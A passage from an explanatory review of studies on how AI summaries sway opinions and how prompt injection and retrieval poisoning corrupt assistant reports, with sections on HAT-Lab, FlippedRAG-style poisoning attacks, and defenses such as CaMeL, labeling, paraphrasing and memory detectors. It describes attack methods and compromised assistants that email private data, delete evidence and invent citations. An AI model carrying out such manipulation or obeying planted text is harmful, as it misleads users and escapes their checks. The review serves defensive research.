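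Press Gazette reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. These figures call for similar caution because no browsing data accompanies them. Chatbot users' most common reason for clicking is to get more detail, but those who click are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source.

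A low click rate doesn't prove that people believe AI summaries, because someone who closes the page without clicking a link may have accepted the summary, dismissed it, or only wanted a simple fact such as a shop's opening hours.

### A one-sided summary of a balanced page

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on belief in which 2,004 US adults saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The sample matched the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Four fifths of the participants also saw a hundred-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written these summaries after being told to stress only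 the benefits or only the harms. The remaining participants, the control group, saw no summary.

The researchers chose the slant, but the summaries used only material from the results on the page, so they gave readers no facts that the control group lacked. Participants then rated their attitude to the product or practice, their intention to use it, and their support for a related policy, each on a six-point scale.

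| Outcome | Shift toward a benefit summary | Shift toward a harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 points | 0.40 points |
| Intention | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
| Policy support | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

The attitudes of people who read the two summaries differed by 0.77 points, even though both groups had the same twelve results. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small but is still notable for a hundred-word summary that repeated part of the page. People in all groups spent about the same time reading.

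The paper's claim in its abstract that summaries shifted all three outcomes is true of the combined test, which looks for an effect of either kind of summary, but benefit summaries by themselves had no clear effect on intentions or policy support. Xu, Dash and colleagues also compared the sizes of the two kinds of summaries' effects directly. The differences could have been due to chance, so the results don't establish that warnings persuade better than praise.

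Whether the page had a summary mattered more than where the summary appeared. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but the difference was clear only for harm summaries, at 0.26 points. Placement had no reliable effect on intentions or policy support.

Benefit summaries had the most influence on people who knew little about the topic. Each extra point of familiarity, on a six-point scale, reduced the summaries' effect on attitudes by 0.19, so two points would cancel roughly the whole average effect. Each extra point of general trust in AI increased the effect by 0.25. Neither familiarity nor trust reliably changed the effect of harm summaries on attitudes, although people who trusted AI more did shift more in their intentions and policy views. Participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so the page may have influenced those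 ratings.

The experiment was artificial in ways that could have made the effects larger or smaller. Participants hadn't chosen to search for the topic, the results weren't clickable, and the web addresses were made up. A person with a real decision to make might read further and correct the first impression, or might read only the summary. The researchers measured opinions right after participants saw the page, so the effects may have faded by the next day.

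### Before or after the reviews

A shopper can compare a summary with the reviews behind it, and the order in which she reads them matters a great deal. For *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 US adults to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants first read each product's Amazon description. Some then read an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the others read the reviews first. All participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

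The summaries came from Amazon, but the researchers had reversed the judgments in some of them, so that "easy to use" became "difficult to use" and the rest of the text stayed much the same. The reviews were also either all favorable or all unfavorable, and sometimes disagreed with the summary. Wang, Goyal and colleagues measured influence as

influence = (rating after − rating before) × direction,

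where the direction is +1 for a favorable text and −1 for an unfavorable one. A positive result therefore always means that the person moved toward the text. On average, people moved 0.64 points toward the summary in their opinion of the product and 0.61 points in their willingness to buy it. The published estimates imply the following shifts in opinion.

| Summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
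|---|---|---|
| Unfavorable | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Favorable | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

An unfavorable summary that came first had by far the largest effect. Favorable summaries may have had little effect partly because the seller's description had already made a good impression, leaving less room for the rating to rise.

Reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary. When the two conflicted, people sided with the reviews, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In those cases, 46% of opinions stayed exactly the same after people read the summary, compared with 23% after they read the reviews. So people who read the reviews can recover from a misleading first impression. But Amazon puts its summary first, and shoppers who stop there don't see the reviews that could correct it.

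The study's reversed summaries were harsher than most real ones, and choosing a dog leash for a hypothetical friend is a low-stakes decision. Four products are also too few to show whether the same pattern holds for hotels or accounting software.

### Why is stated scepticism a weak guide?

Wang, Goyal and colleagues also had participants rank the description, summary and reviews by how helpful each was. People ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in roughly 27 to 28%. The researchers call this "unrecognized reliance". They hadn't planned the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

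The result is weaker evidence than it first appears that people overlook AI's influence in particular. In 27.8% of judgments about buying, participants ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more, and in 4.8% they made the reverse mistake. But they ranked the reviews higher far more often, so they had far more chances to make the first mistake. If these percentages all describe the same set of cases, rankings that favored the reviews were wrong about 33% of the time (27.8 ÷ 84.4), and those that favored the summary were wrong about 31% of the time (4.8 ÷ 15.6). Participants seem to have been about equally bad at judging the influence of both sources. "Helpful" also isn't quite the same as "influential", since a summary can lower someone's opinion of a camera and still seem useless to her.

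Even so, being wrong a third of the time is poor when guessing would be wrong half the time, and these people had read both sources minutes earlier. The task is difficult because readers can't observe what they would have thought without the summary. An experiment can estimate that from a comparison group, but a survey can only ask them to guess. In the book-buying experiment, most of the people a chatbot had steered noticed no bias.

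Scepticism doesn't reliably lead to checking. In the Reuters Institute survey, 46% of those who trusted AI search answers said they regularly clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. People may click mainly to learn more, or those who click may come to trust the answers because the sources support them. Some distrustful people probably skip the summary, which would be sensible, but the survey question didn't measure that.

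General trust in AI predicted how far benefit summaries moved people in the search experiment, but harm summaries shifted attitudes with no reliable difference between trusting and distrusting readers. So among Americans who have come across AI summaries, the 46% who express little or no trust in them may still be influenced by what they read.

### When is it reasonable to rely on a summary?

Being influenced by a summary isn't a mistake if the summary is right, and most of what Google's summaries contain matches their sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery split 7,491 of these summaries into 98,020 claims and had a language model check each one against the cited pages. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

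| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Cited pages support the claim | 89.0% |
| Cited pages don't address it | 7.0% |
| Cited pages contradict it | 2.7% |
| Cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |

A claim may be true even if the cited pages don't support it. One summary named a ticket seller for a music festival, and the name may have been right, but none of the cited pages mentioned that seller. Other errors were clearer. One summary said the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, but the cited page said it would only loop past. A supported claim can also be false if the page is wrong.

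An average summary contained about 13 claims. If each had an independent 2.7% chance of contradicting its sources, then

P(at least one contradiction) = 1 − (1 − 0.027)¹³ ≈ 30%.

The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same summaries. Even so, someone who needs one fact from a summary is much less likely to encounter an error than someone who relies on every sentence.

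These rates may not apply to the questions that matter most, because more than a third of the summaries were about sports and only 74 were about health. The websites cited in Google's summaries were more credible, on average, than those in the ordinary results on the same page, but a source's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim.

The realistic alternative to a summary is often a glance at a few headlines, not a careful reading of eight pages. By that standard, relying on the summary can be quite reasonable, especially since its sources tend to be better. Whether to check further depends on the stakes. Checking is worthwhile when

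p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the summary contains an error that would change the decision, L is the loss if it does, and c is the cost of a check that would catch it. A wrong finishing time for an awards show costs a viewer almost nothing. If the bookkeeper is about to pay an €8,000 invoice, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong account number means an expected loss of €8, which is easily worth a short phone call. Some respondents to the Reuters Institute survey described a similar rule, treating the AI answer as a first pass and checking elsewhere on subjects such as health and politics. The browsing records don't show how often people follow it.

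The type of check matters too. Opening a cited page can expose a wrong number, but it wouldn't have helped much with the raw milk summaries, because their claims all came from the search results. To notice the slant, a reader would have had to read the results that the summary left out.

The rule also works best when errors are accidental, because such errors occur in trivial and important summaries alike. An average error rate is then a fair starting estimate for p. But an attacker will concentrate on the summaries where a false statement benefits them most, so p will be highest where L is large.

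## Do people notice, or change their minds, when the report has been tampered with?

Whether people notice tampering and whether they believe the tampered report are separate questions. If the bookkeeper reads a summary that contains the thief's bank details, she might find it odd and pay anyway, or notice nothing and still phone the supplier because she always does. One large experiment has measured how often people notice tampering, and three small ones have measured how much it changes their opinions. None of them measured both in the same people.

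### Nine tasks with a compromised assistant

Li and colleagues, who introduced the term "agent-mediated deception", ran the large experiment. They built a test platform called HAT-Lab and recruited 303 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nearly nine in ten had a degree, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each person did three of nine realistic tasks with an assistant running on GPT-4o. The researchers had tampered with all nine tasks, and the attacks had worked on GPT-4o 98.9% of the time in earlier tests.

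In six tasks, the attack mainly corrupted what the assistant told its user:

- Hidden text in a CV moved a job candidate up the ranking.
- Hidden text in a depression questionnaire led the assistant to report a dangerously high score for a patient who was not severely depressed.
- A comment in a programmer's code skewed the assessment of that code.
- A web page got the assistant to switch off its own search tool and invent citations.
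- A planted developer guide led it to recommend a malicious software package.
- A ride company's tool description got it to add $10 to a competitor's fare.

In two other tasks, the assistant did something harmful itself. In one, it emailed private information to an attacker and deleted the evidence, and in the other, it mentioned a user's heart surgery in a flight booking. In the ninth task, the assistant only spelled "University" the German way in a cover letter, which hardly counts as slanting a report.

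Every participant got one of three warnings. Some saw a disclaimer once, at the start. Others saw an icon and a short reminder beside each of the assistant's answers. The rest got a dialog box when the output was suspicious, which they had to acknowledge before continuing. The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" and, if so, what.

With the disclaimer, people sensed something unusual 8.6% of the time. The reminder raised this to 20.0%, and the interrupting alert raised it to 25.0%. People described the attack correctly 2.7% of the time with the disclaimer and apparently 17.2% with the alert, although the paper labels the 17.2% figure inconsistently.

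### What do those percentages count?

The paper's abstract reports that 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks, but this figure seems to be a share of tasks rather than people. The paper's text describes three balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 participants, while its tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The overall noticing rate of 14.1% is consistent only with the group sizes in the tables. No whole number of people out of 183 rounds to 8.6%, but 47 of the 549 tasks they did rounds to that figure.

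Another table in the paper shows that 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, noticed something at least once. This is less alarming than the 8.6% figure, partly because it includes people who had the stronger warnings. Still, nearly three quarters went through three corrupted tasks without reporting anything odd.

The conflicting group sizes also weaken the comparison of warnings. Li and colleagues say they assigned people to warnings at random and got balanced groups, which can't be right if one group was three times as large as the others. If they recruited the groups at different times or in different ways, some of the difference in results between warnings may come from differences between the people who saw them.

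Two features of the questionnaire probably raised the detection rates. An answer of "unsure" counted as noticing. Also, the sample questionnaire in the paper asks participants what they noticed and then discloses that someone had manipulated the output. Anyone who had read that had good reason to be suspicious when answering about the next task. But people spending their own firm's money might look harder than participants paid to finish three exercises.

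A more serious problem is that there was no untampered version of any task. A useful measure of noticing would be

detection = P(senses something, if tampered) − P(senses something, if clean).

HAT-Lab measured how often people questioned corrupted reports, but not how often they would have questioned honest ones. A person who distrusts everything would score 100% on this measure without being able to tell the two apart. If people would also have questioned 8% of clean answers, the 8.6% would represent almost no detection. The interrupting alert makes this problem worse, because a dialog box about suspicious output is itself a reason to say that something seemed unusual. The rise in correct descriptions is better evidence that the alert helped, since few people would guess correctly how an attack worked.

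### Where the interrupting alert helped

The alert made a large difference in some tasks and little in others.

| Task | What the tampering did | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Invented citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | Oddly spelled word | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | Private data sent out, evidence deleted | 9.3% | 15% |
| Travel | Competitor's fare inflated | 7.9% | 15% |

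Li and colleagues explain the pattern by the effort of checking. Someone who has just been interrupted can glance at a letter or a search result, but checking a fare or the state of a mailbox takes more effort. This explanation is plausible, and it would explain why a warning alone may not be enough for the bookkeeper if she has no quick way to confirm an account number.

The experiment didn't isolate the effort of checking, though, because the tasks also differed in how visible the tampering was. A misspelled word is visible to anyone who looks, but a fare with $10 added looks like any other fare. The numbers are also small. If the alert group had 60 people doing three tasks each, about 20 of them saw any one task, so 15% would be three people. On the travel task, the alert may have helped one or two people, or nobody.

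Every task also contained an attack, so the alert could never interrupt someone over a harmless answer, as it could in a real product. People who had seen several false alarms might click through the next one.

Participants who missed the attack often said they trusted AI more after the study, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One IT worker said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". Li and colleagues conclude that people take a warning as a sign of a well-run system. Users who have been deceived are mistaken to draw that conclusion. However, some of the extra trust may reflect three tasks that seemed to go well.

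### Who noticed?

People who said they often double-check AI output noticed about the same share of the attacks (8.3%) as those who said they do so less often (8.2%). The more confident participants noticed 8.0% and the less confident 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Reactions during the task seemed to matter far more. People who found the output inconsistent with what they expected noticed 24.3% of attacks, compared with 6.9% for everyone else, and the gap between those who distrusted the output and those who trusted it was similar. Li and colleagues call these reactions key predictors and link them to a "security mindset", a habit of questioning what the assistant does. But participants rated consistency and trust after finishing the task, so noticing an attack may have caused the distrust. Someone who has spotted an invented citation, for example, will naturally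 say that the answer was inconsistent and that she didn't trust it.

The claim that experts do worse has even weaker support. With the disclaimer, technical professionals noticed 6.8% of attacks and other participants noticed 9.6%. Based on the group sizes in the paper's tables, that is 14 of 207 tasks against 33 of 342. At the other participants' rate, the professionals would have noticed about 20. Chance could easily produce a gap of six, and the paper reports no statistical test of the difference.

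The two groups also did different mixes of tasks, because the researchers steered participants with relevant backgrounds toward the coding and medical ones. On the two coding tasks, professionals noticed 0% and 9.1% of attacks, while other participants noticed 8.1% and 13.5%, but those comparisons rest on even fewer people. The results give no sign that technical skill helps people notice attacks, but they don't establish that it makes people less likely to notice them.

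### Is it automation bias?

Li and colleagues connect their results to automation bias. They suggest that an assistant might encourage this bias because it saves effort, writes fluently and confidently, and converses in a way that leads people to treat it as a social partner.

Some participants' comments fit this account. One student reported checking only "the first few things" and trusting the assistant once those matched. An IT professional said he had been too focused on solving the problem to notice any alerts. Only 24% of the people shown the opening disclaimer remembered seeing it.

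However, the researchers had no comparison group doing the same tasks without an assistant, so they could not show that the assistant caused the lack of checking. The hidden text would not mislead a clinician who added up the answers on a depression questionnaire herself, and a traveler who opened both ride apps would see the real fares. Relying on the assistant therefore probably exposed people to the error in those tasks, but a comparison group would have shown how many mistakes they make on their own.

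HAT-Lab also doesn't report what people decided. A participant who missed the hidden text in the CV may still have picked a different candidate, and one who felt uneasy may have followed the recommendation anyway. The results show that people often fail to report tampering, which is consistent with automation bias, but they can't show how much of that bias there was or how many bad decisions it led to.

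### Poisoning the documents behind an answer

The three experiments on opinion come mostly from one team at Wuhan University. Each experiment accompanied a new attack on retrieval-augmented generation that had the same aim as the one-sided articles about lacquer.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FlippedRAG*, start with documents that already argue for the attacker's side. They get the target system to repeat the passages it has retrieved, and use these to train a stand-in for its search tool. They then use the stand-in to find a few words that will move a document up the results when added to its start. In a test on 30 controversial questions, the attack moved the answer toward the attacker's side on 30% to 57% of the questions, depending on the search tool and the model. Asking an untouched system the same questions twice produced such a change on only 7% to 10%.

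*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) targets a whole set of related questions, because a user exploring a subject asks more than one. A language model lightly edits a document to cover points common to many of the questions while keeping its stance. The attacker then adds a few words that improve the document's rank for the entire set. The reported change in the answers' stance averages about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (opposed) to 2 (supportive). But answers from a clean system also varied by about 0.24, so only about half of the change came from the attack.

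*DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more indirect attack, which poisons the subjects surrounding the one the attacker cares about. To persuade people that AI stocks are or aren't a bubble, an attacker might leave that question alone and slant the answers about Microsoft's shares or the dot-com crash. This could work because a company may have told its assistant to stay neutral on a sensitive question without thinking of the related ones. With ten planted documents per subject, the attack moved 12% to 33% of the answers to related questions toward the attacker's side.

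### How far did opinions move?

In the *FlippedRAG* user study, 27 people used a question-answering service with clean documents and another 27 used the same service after the attack. Both groups then rated their views on three subjects from 1 (opposed) to 7 (supportive). The *Topic-FlipRAG* study used the same design with 54 college students, who each had three rounds of questions on two subjects. That paper reports ratings from 0 to 1, which are converted here to the seven-point scale.

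| Subject | Attacker's side | Clean service | Poisoned service | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | Support | 4.88 | 5.55 | 0.67 |
| Corporate income tax | Oppose | 3.59 | 2.70 | 0.89 |
| Medical aid in dying | Oppose | 4.70 | 2.66 | 2.04 |
| Becoming vegetarian | Support | 3.70 | 4.66 | 0.96 |
| Colonizing space | Oppose | 5.56 | 4.54 | 1.02 |

The top three rows are from Chen and colleagues, and the other two are from *Topic-FlipRAG*. All five gaps are in the direction the attacker wanted. On medical aid in dying, the average went from mild support to clear opposition.

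Chen and colleagues report that all three of their gaps are statistically significant, though the smallest, on genetically modified organisms, only barely is. Their published averages and spreads imply that the true gap on that topic could be anything from almost nothing to about 1.3 points. The *Topic-FlipRAG* paper reports no significance test for its two subjects.

The *FlippedRAG* abstract describes "a notable 20% shift in user cognition". That seems to be the average gap of 1.2 points divided by the scale's six-point range. It doesn't mean that a fifth of the participants changed their minds. Neither study can show that anyone did, because participants didn't rate their views beforehand. The gap could partly reflect differences between the groups that existed from the start. This is a real possibility with 27 people per group, and neither paper reports random assignment.

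### Before and after

The *DiscourseFlip* study fixes both of those faults. It was a randomized experiment with 81 college students, and the reported percentages are consistent with three groups of 27. One group used a clean service and another used a poisoned one. Both groups had four rounds of questions and answers about Joe Biden and four about the basketball player LeBron James, and rated their views before and after. The third group used the poisoned service and judged whether someone had manipulated the answers.

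Of the 27 people who used the poisoned service and rated its views, 14 (51.85%) moved toward the attacker's side. The average shift was 22.57% for Biden and 23.72% for James. Since the ratings ran from 0 to 1, a shift of 23% probably means 0.23 of the full scale, or about 1.4 points on a 7-point scale.

The paper doesn't specify whose shifts went into that average, which makes a large difference to how strong the attack appears. If the average covers all 27 people, and the 13 others didn't move toward the attacker's side, then the 14 who did must have moved by at least 2.6 points on average, which would be a remarkable change after four answers. If it covers only those 14, the average shift for the whole group was at most about 0.7 points.

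The share of people who moved also needs a comparison, because some people will give a different rating the second time whatever they read. The effect of the poisoning is

effect = (after − before, poisoned service) − (after − before, clean service).

Gong and colleagues describe opinions in the clean group as largely stable, which suggests the second part is small. They report no statistical test of the difference.

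### Asked to look for manipulation

The students whose job was to look for manipulation came to the following conclusions.

| Conclusion | Biden | James |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had manipulated the answers about him | 22.2% | 7.4% |
| Someone had manipulated the answers, but about another person or issue | 51.9% | 40.7% |
| The answers were normal | 25.9% | 51.9% |

The paper combines the bottom two rows and reports that over 85% either saw nothing wrong or named the wrong target. That average is accurate, but it doesn't show how many people were suspicious. About three quarters of the students thought someone had manipulated the answers about Biden, and nearly half thought so of the answers about James.

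Some of those who named the "wrong" target may have been partly right. The attack slants answers about people and issues related to its subject, so a student who said those answers were slanted was correct, but she missed their purpose. That matters if she discounts the answers about the related issue but still lets them influence her view of Biden.

These rates look far higher than the 8.6% in HAT-Lab, but the students had been told to look for manipulation, and most assistant users haven't been. This group also wasn't shown any clean answers. People searching for bias can find it in honest text, particularly about a politician, so some of the suspicion may not have been caused by the attack.

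Different students did the rating and the detecting, so the study can't show whether suspicion protects anyone. People who sensed something wrong may have kept their opinions, or they may have changed them anyway, as readers of an openly partisan newspaper sometimes do.

### How much do these results carry over?

College students took part in two of the three studies, and the *FlippedRAG* paper doesn't describe its participants. The team probably recruited them near Wuhan, in which case few would have had firm views on corporate income tax or an American basketball player. People generally change their minds more easily about things they haven't thought much about. A voter with a settled opinion of Biden might not change it after four answers, or even after many more.

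The participants were also new to the services, so they had never seen them be wrong, and they were reading the answers because a researcher had asked them to. Someone who has used the same assistant for two years might trust it more, or might have learned where it tends to make mistakes. She could also check other sources, and would have a reason to if the question mattered to her.

The systems were probably easier to manipulate than a current commercial assistant. The laboratory tests in all three papers used mostly small open models. *DiscourseFlip* used versions with their refusal training removed and instructed them to treat the retrieved documents as absolute truth, even where the documents conflicted with the models' own knowledge. If the service in the user study was set up the same way, it would have passed on slanted material that a more careful assistant might have balanced or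 attributed to its source.

Participants gave all their ratings right after reading the answers, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted a day. Some may also have repeated what they had read, especially if rating the same subject twice revealed the study's purpose. Lasting effects are hard to study ethically. Chen and colleagues told everyone about the attack when the experiment ended, which ended the deception. A later study could wait a week before asking people again and explaining the deception, but it would leave them misled in the meantime.

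Short exposure could also make the effect look smaller than it is. These students read three or four answers on each subject, but someone who relies on an assistant might read dozens from the same poisoned collection over a year. None of the studies tested whether each further answer would influence that person less as their opinion settled, or whether the effects would accumulate.

The shifts are larger than those in the search experiment, where a one-sided summary moved attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. One reason may be that people in that experiment could see the balanced results under the summary. Another may be that small published studies tend to overstate effects, because a small effect in a small group is hard to tell from chance and less likely to be published. The search experiment had more than 2,000 participants, so it gives a more reliable estimate of the effect's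 size, even though nobody had tampered with its sources.

Of all these results, the *DiscourseFlip* experiment best connects a tampered source to a changed belief. It had the system generate its own answers from poisoned documents, assigned people at random, and measured each person's opinion before and after. However, its reporting leaves the size of the effect uncertain by a factor of about two. The *FlippedRAG* figures give a clearer effect size but are weaker evidence that the tampering caused the change.

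An attack on the documents doesn't slant every answer, so the shift measured in all three studies depends on both how often the attack slanted an answer and how much a slanted answer changed participants' decisions. None of the papers reports how many of the answers participants read were slanted. If only half were, the effect of reading a slanted answer would be larger than the averages suggest.

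All seven topics were also matters of opinion. Someone who reads good arguments for one side and moves a little toward it is behaving reasonably, and she couldn't tell from the text that the selection was rigged. A false account number is different because there is a right answer, which a phone call would reveal. HAT-Lab came closer to this with its inflated fare and wrong depression score, but it recorded whether people felt that something was wrong, not whether they booked the car or believed the diagnosis.

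## Which technical safeguards protect the report?

Few people notice a tampered report, so software should ideally stop the tampering before they read it. The best-developed safeguards against prompt injection limit what an assistant can do, for example by restricting which tools it may use and where it may send data. But to slant a summary, an attacker only needs the assistant to be able to answer its user, and blocking that would make the assistant useless.

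### What limits on actions achieve

CaMeL, a well-known system of this kind, splits the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the outside text, and writes a short program that fixes which tools can run and in what order. A quarantined model reads the emails and web pages but has no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where several agents pass work to each other. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and 0.0% with a new version that also keeps outside data apart when agents communicate.

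If the bookkeeper's assistant used CaMeL, her request would become a program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model summarize it, and shows her the result. The thief's text couldn't add another step, such as forwarding the invoice. But the quarantined model would still read that text before writing the summary, so the text could influence what she is told. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an assistant emails the day's schedule to its user's boss. With a fixed plan, an instruction planted in the calendar can't add actions, but it can completely change the email's content.

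OpenAI acknowledges this gap in one of its products. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting for enterprise customers in February, and the company extended it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode restricts web access and turns off several features, so a planted instruction has fewer ways to send data out. On its help page for the setting, *Lockdown Mode*, OpenAI warns that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still "cause an incorrect answer". The setting also leaves the assistant's memory on and limits browsing to saved copies of pages, which may be out of date.

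Other defenses also define attacks by what the assistant does, as AgentVisor and CounterSteer do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the threat model now standard in this field, which covers the integrity of consequential actions and the confidentiality of data. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes a check in which a model reads an email while software monitors whether the model tries to use a tool. If it doesn't, the check treats the email as safe, so the thief's email would pass.

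*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack "content-only manipulation". In its example, an invoice is for $500 and a planted instruction tells the assistant to report $50. A check on which tools ran, and in what order, would find nothing wrong.

Limits on an assistant's actions can still reduce the damage from an attack on the report. In Permiso's Copilot attack, a limit on data flows could have kept the user's private messages out of the link, but it could not have kept the false alert out of the summary. Limits can also stop an assistant from deleting the email that would expose a false summary, or from saving a stranger's opinion to memory.

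Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define what protecting the assistant's conclusions would require. If q is the user's question, d is the outside material and J is the assistant's conclusion, then for every irrelevant addition δ,

J(q, d + δ) = J(q, d).

An addition is irrelevant if a perfect reasoner would give the same answer without it, and irrelevant additions shouldn't change an assistant's answer. For example, a manuscript shouldn't get a better review because it contains a claim to be the best work in its field. Qu and colleagues find that CaMeL doesn't enforce this requirement, and that tools for deleting planted instructions help only in part. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes the same weakness in Progent, which enforces rules about tool use but doesn't address attacks that affect only text.

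The definition works well for hidden praise but less well for the lacquer company's accurate articles. Those articles are relevant evidence, so even a perfect reasoner might change its answer after reading them. The definition doesn't specify how much change is too much.

### Cleaning and labeling the text

The most direct safeguard against hidden text is to give the model only what a person would see, which is Gibney's first recommendation. In his August test, this would have removed all 472 hidden characters, along with the false sum. It would not have removed the forged message in the September test, which was in plain view.

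Text can also be visible but hard to notice. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, put faint or tiny text on web pages and gave models a screenshot along with the page's code. The models that were better at reading images seemed more likely to pick up such text, so screenshots may protect users less as models improve at reading them.

Software can flag hidden text as well as remove it, so that someone can ask why it was there. Hidden text also has legitimate uses, so a flag doesn't prove an attack.

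Another approach, which researchers call spotlighting, is to label outside text as untrusted. A related method, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text. Labels can help a model distinguish its user's words from outside text, but not a real supplier's email from a forged one, since both come from outside. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) makes this point about documents and also describes a problem with long sessions, in which an assistant may condense the conversation so far into a summary. In the systems the paper examines, that summary mixes text from the user, outside documents and the attacker, and the model then receives all of it as the user's words.

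### A test of labels and paraphrasing

*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, June 2026) tested these methods against planted text that imitates the document around it. In one example, a document rates an investment fund as medium-high risk, and a planted passage written like an analyst's commentary says the true risk is low. The planted passage is closer to a false claim than to a command.

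Pai also tested paraphrasing, in which a separate model rewrites the document in neutral language before the assistant reads it, and Llama Guard 4, a classifier that blocks documents it flags as unsafe. The table shows how often the assistant followed the planted text.

| Safeguard | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Label outside text | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
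| Repeat the request | 8.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Paraphrase | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Paraphrase and label | 3.3% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 11.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% |

Paraphrasing was the only single method that substantially helped all three models. The evidence is strongest for Gemini, where successful attacks fell from 19 in 90 trials to 3. The drops for Haiku (13 to 4) and Llama (20 to 9) could more easily be partly due to chance.

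Pai suggests that paraphrasing works because it removes the authoritative tone and keeps the facts. If so, it should help against planted opinions, but it would not remove a false account number. It also worked less well on financial documents, where genuine text often sounds authoritative too. Attacks using these documents still succeeded in 3.3% to 13.3% of trials, depending on the model.

The paper reports no "over-refusal" with paraphrasing and a rate of 90% or more with Llama Guard, but this comparison is misleading. Those figures are shares of the failed tasks only, and for Gemini the share was just 62.5%. All 3,510 trials contained an attack, so a refusal may have been sensible. The test can't measure how often any of these methods would spoil the summary of an honest document. This matters for paraphrasing because each rewrite could drop a qualification.

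Pai's attacks also didn't adapt to the safeguards, and attacks that do can succeed far more often. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), labeling and repeating the request kept the success rate of a standard set of fixed attacks on agents as low as 1%. When the researchers used an automated search to find attacks that worked against each method, the rate rose above 95% for both.

### What detectors miss, and what they flag

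Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested how well an injection detector handles plain false statements, using memory software made by the author's own company. The software's screening caught 83.2% of planted instructions in one test. Karunanidhi then added 360 ordinary-sounding false memories, such as a wrong count of the user's Spotify playlists, which made up about 1.2% of the collection. The screening stopped none of them, and the share of questions the assistant answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi argues that better screening of the text alone wouldn't solve this, because the software can't recognize a wrong count without access to the right one.

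Some detectors look for bias instead of instructions. The one that Seo and colleagues tested on planted memories caught 82.1% of them, with a false positive rate of 5.6%. These figures sound good, but their practical value depends on how rare planted notes are. If the bookkeeper's assistant has saved 10,000 notes and 10 of them are planted, then on average

real alarms = 10 × 0.821 ≈ 8.2

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.056 ≈ 559.4.

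The detector would raise about 568 alarms, of which about 8 would be real. She would read roughly 69 flagged notes for each planted one she found, and the detector would miss about two planted notes. If the assistant deleted every flagged note automatically, it would lose one in eighteen of its legitimate memories. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%.

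The same detector would be much more useful on a batch of notes that was already suspicious. If 1,000 of the 10,000 notes were planted, about 62% of its alarms would be real. It might therefore work better for checking notes from one dubious website than for constantly monitoring everything the assistant remembers.

Another option is to give more weight to notes from trusted sources. Leaving out some minor terms, Karunanidhi's software ranks memories by

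score = a × similarity to the question + b × trust in the source.

Notes from the user's own conversations have a trust value of 0.7, and outside notes have 0. An outside note ranks above one of the user's own if its similarity to the question is greater by more than 0.7 × b / a. With the default weights (a = 0.60 for similarity, b = 0.15 for trust), that margin is 0.175. The false memories were worded to match the question, and their similarity to it was 0.32 higher than that of the genuine ones, so the trust value made no measurable difference.

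Karunanidhi then raised the margin to 0.544, and accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%. But in a test with no attack, where the correct information came from outside, the higher margin cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%, because none of the notes containing the answers could rank high enough for the assistant to see them. This setting would serve a bookkeeper very badly, because she learns most of what she knows about suppliers from their emails. Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of retrieved notes that can come from outside, so that they neither dominate the results nor disappear from them, but hasn't tested this.

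### Training the model to ignore instructions

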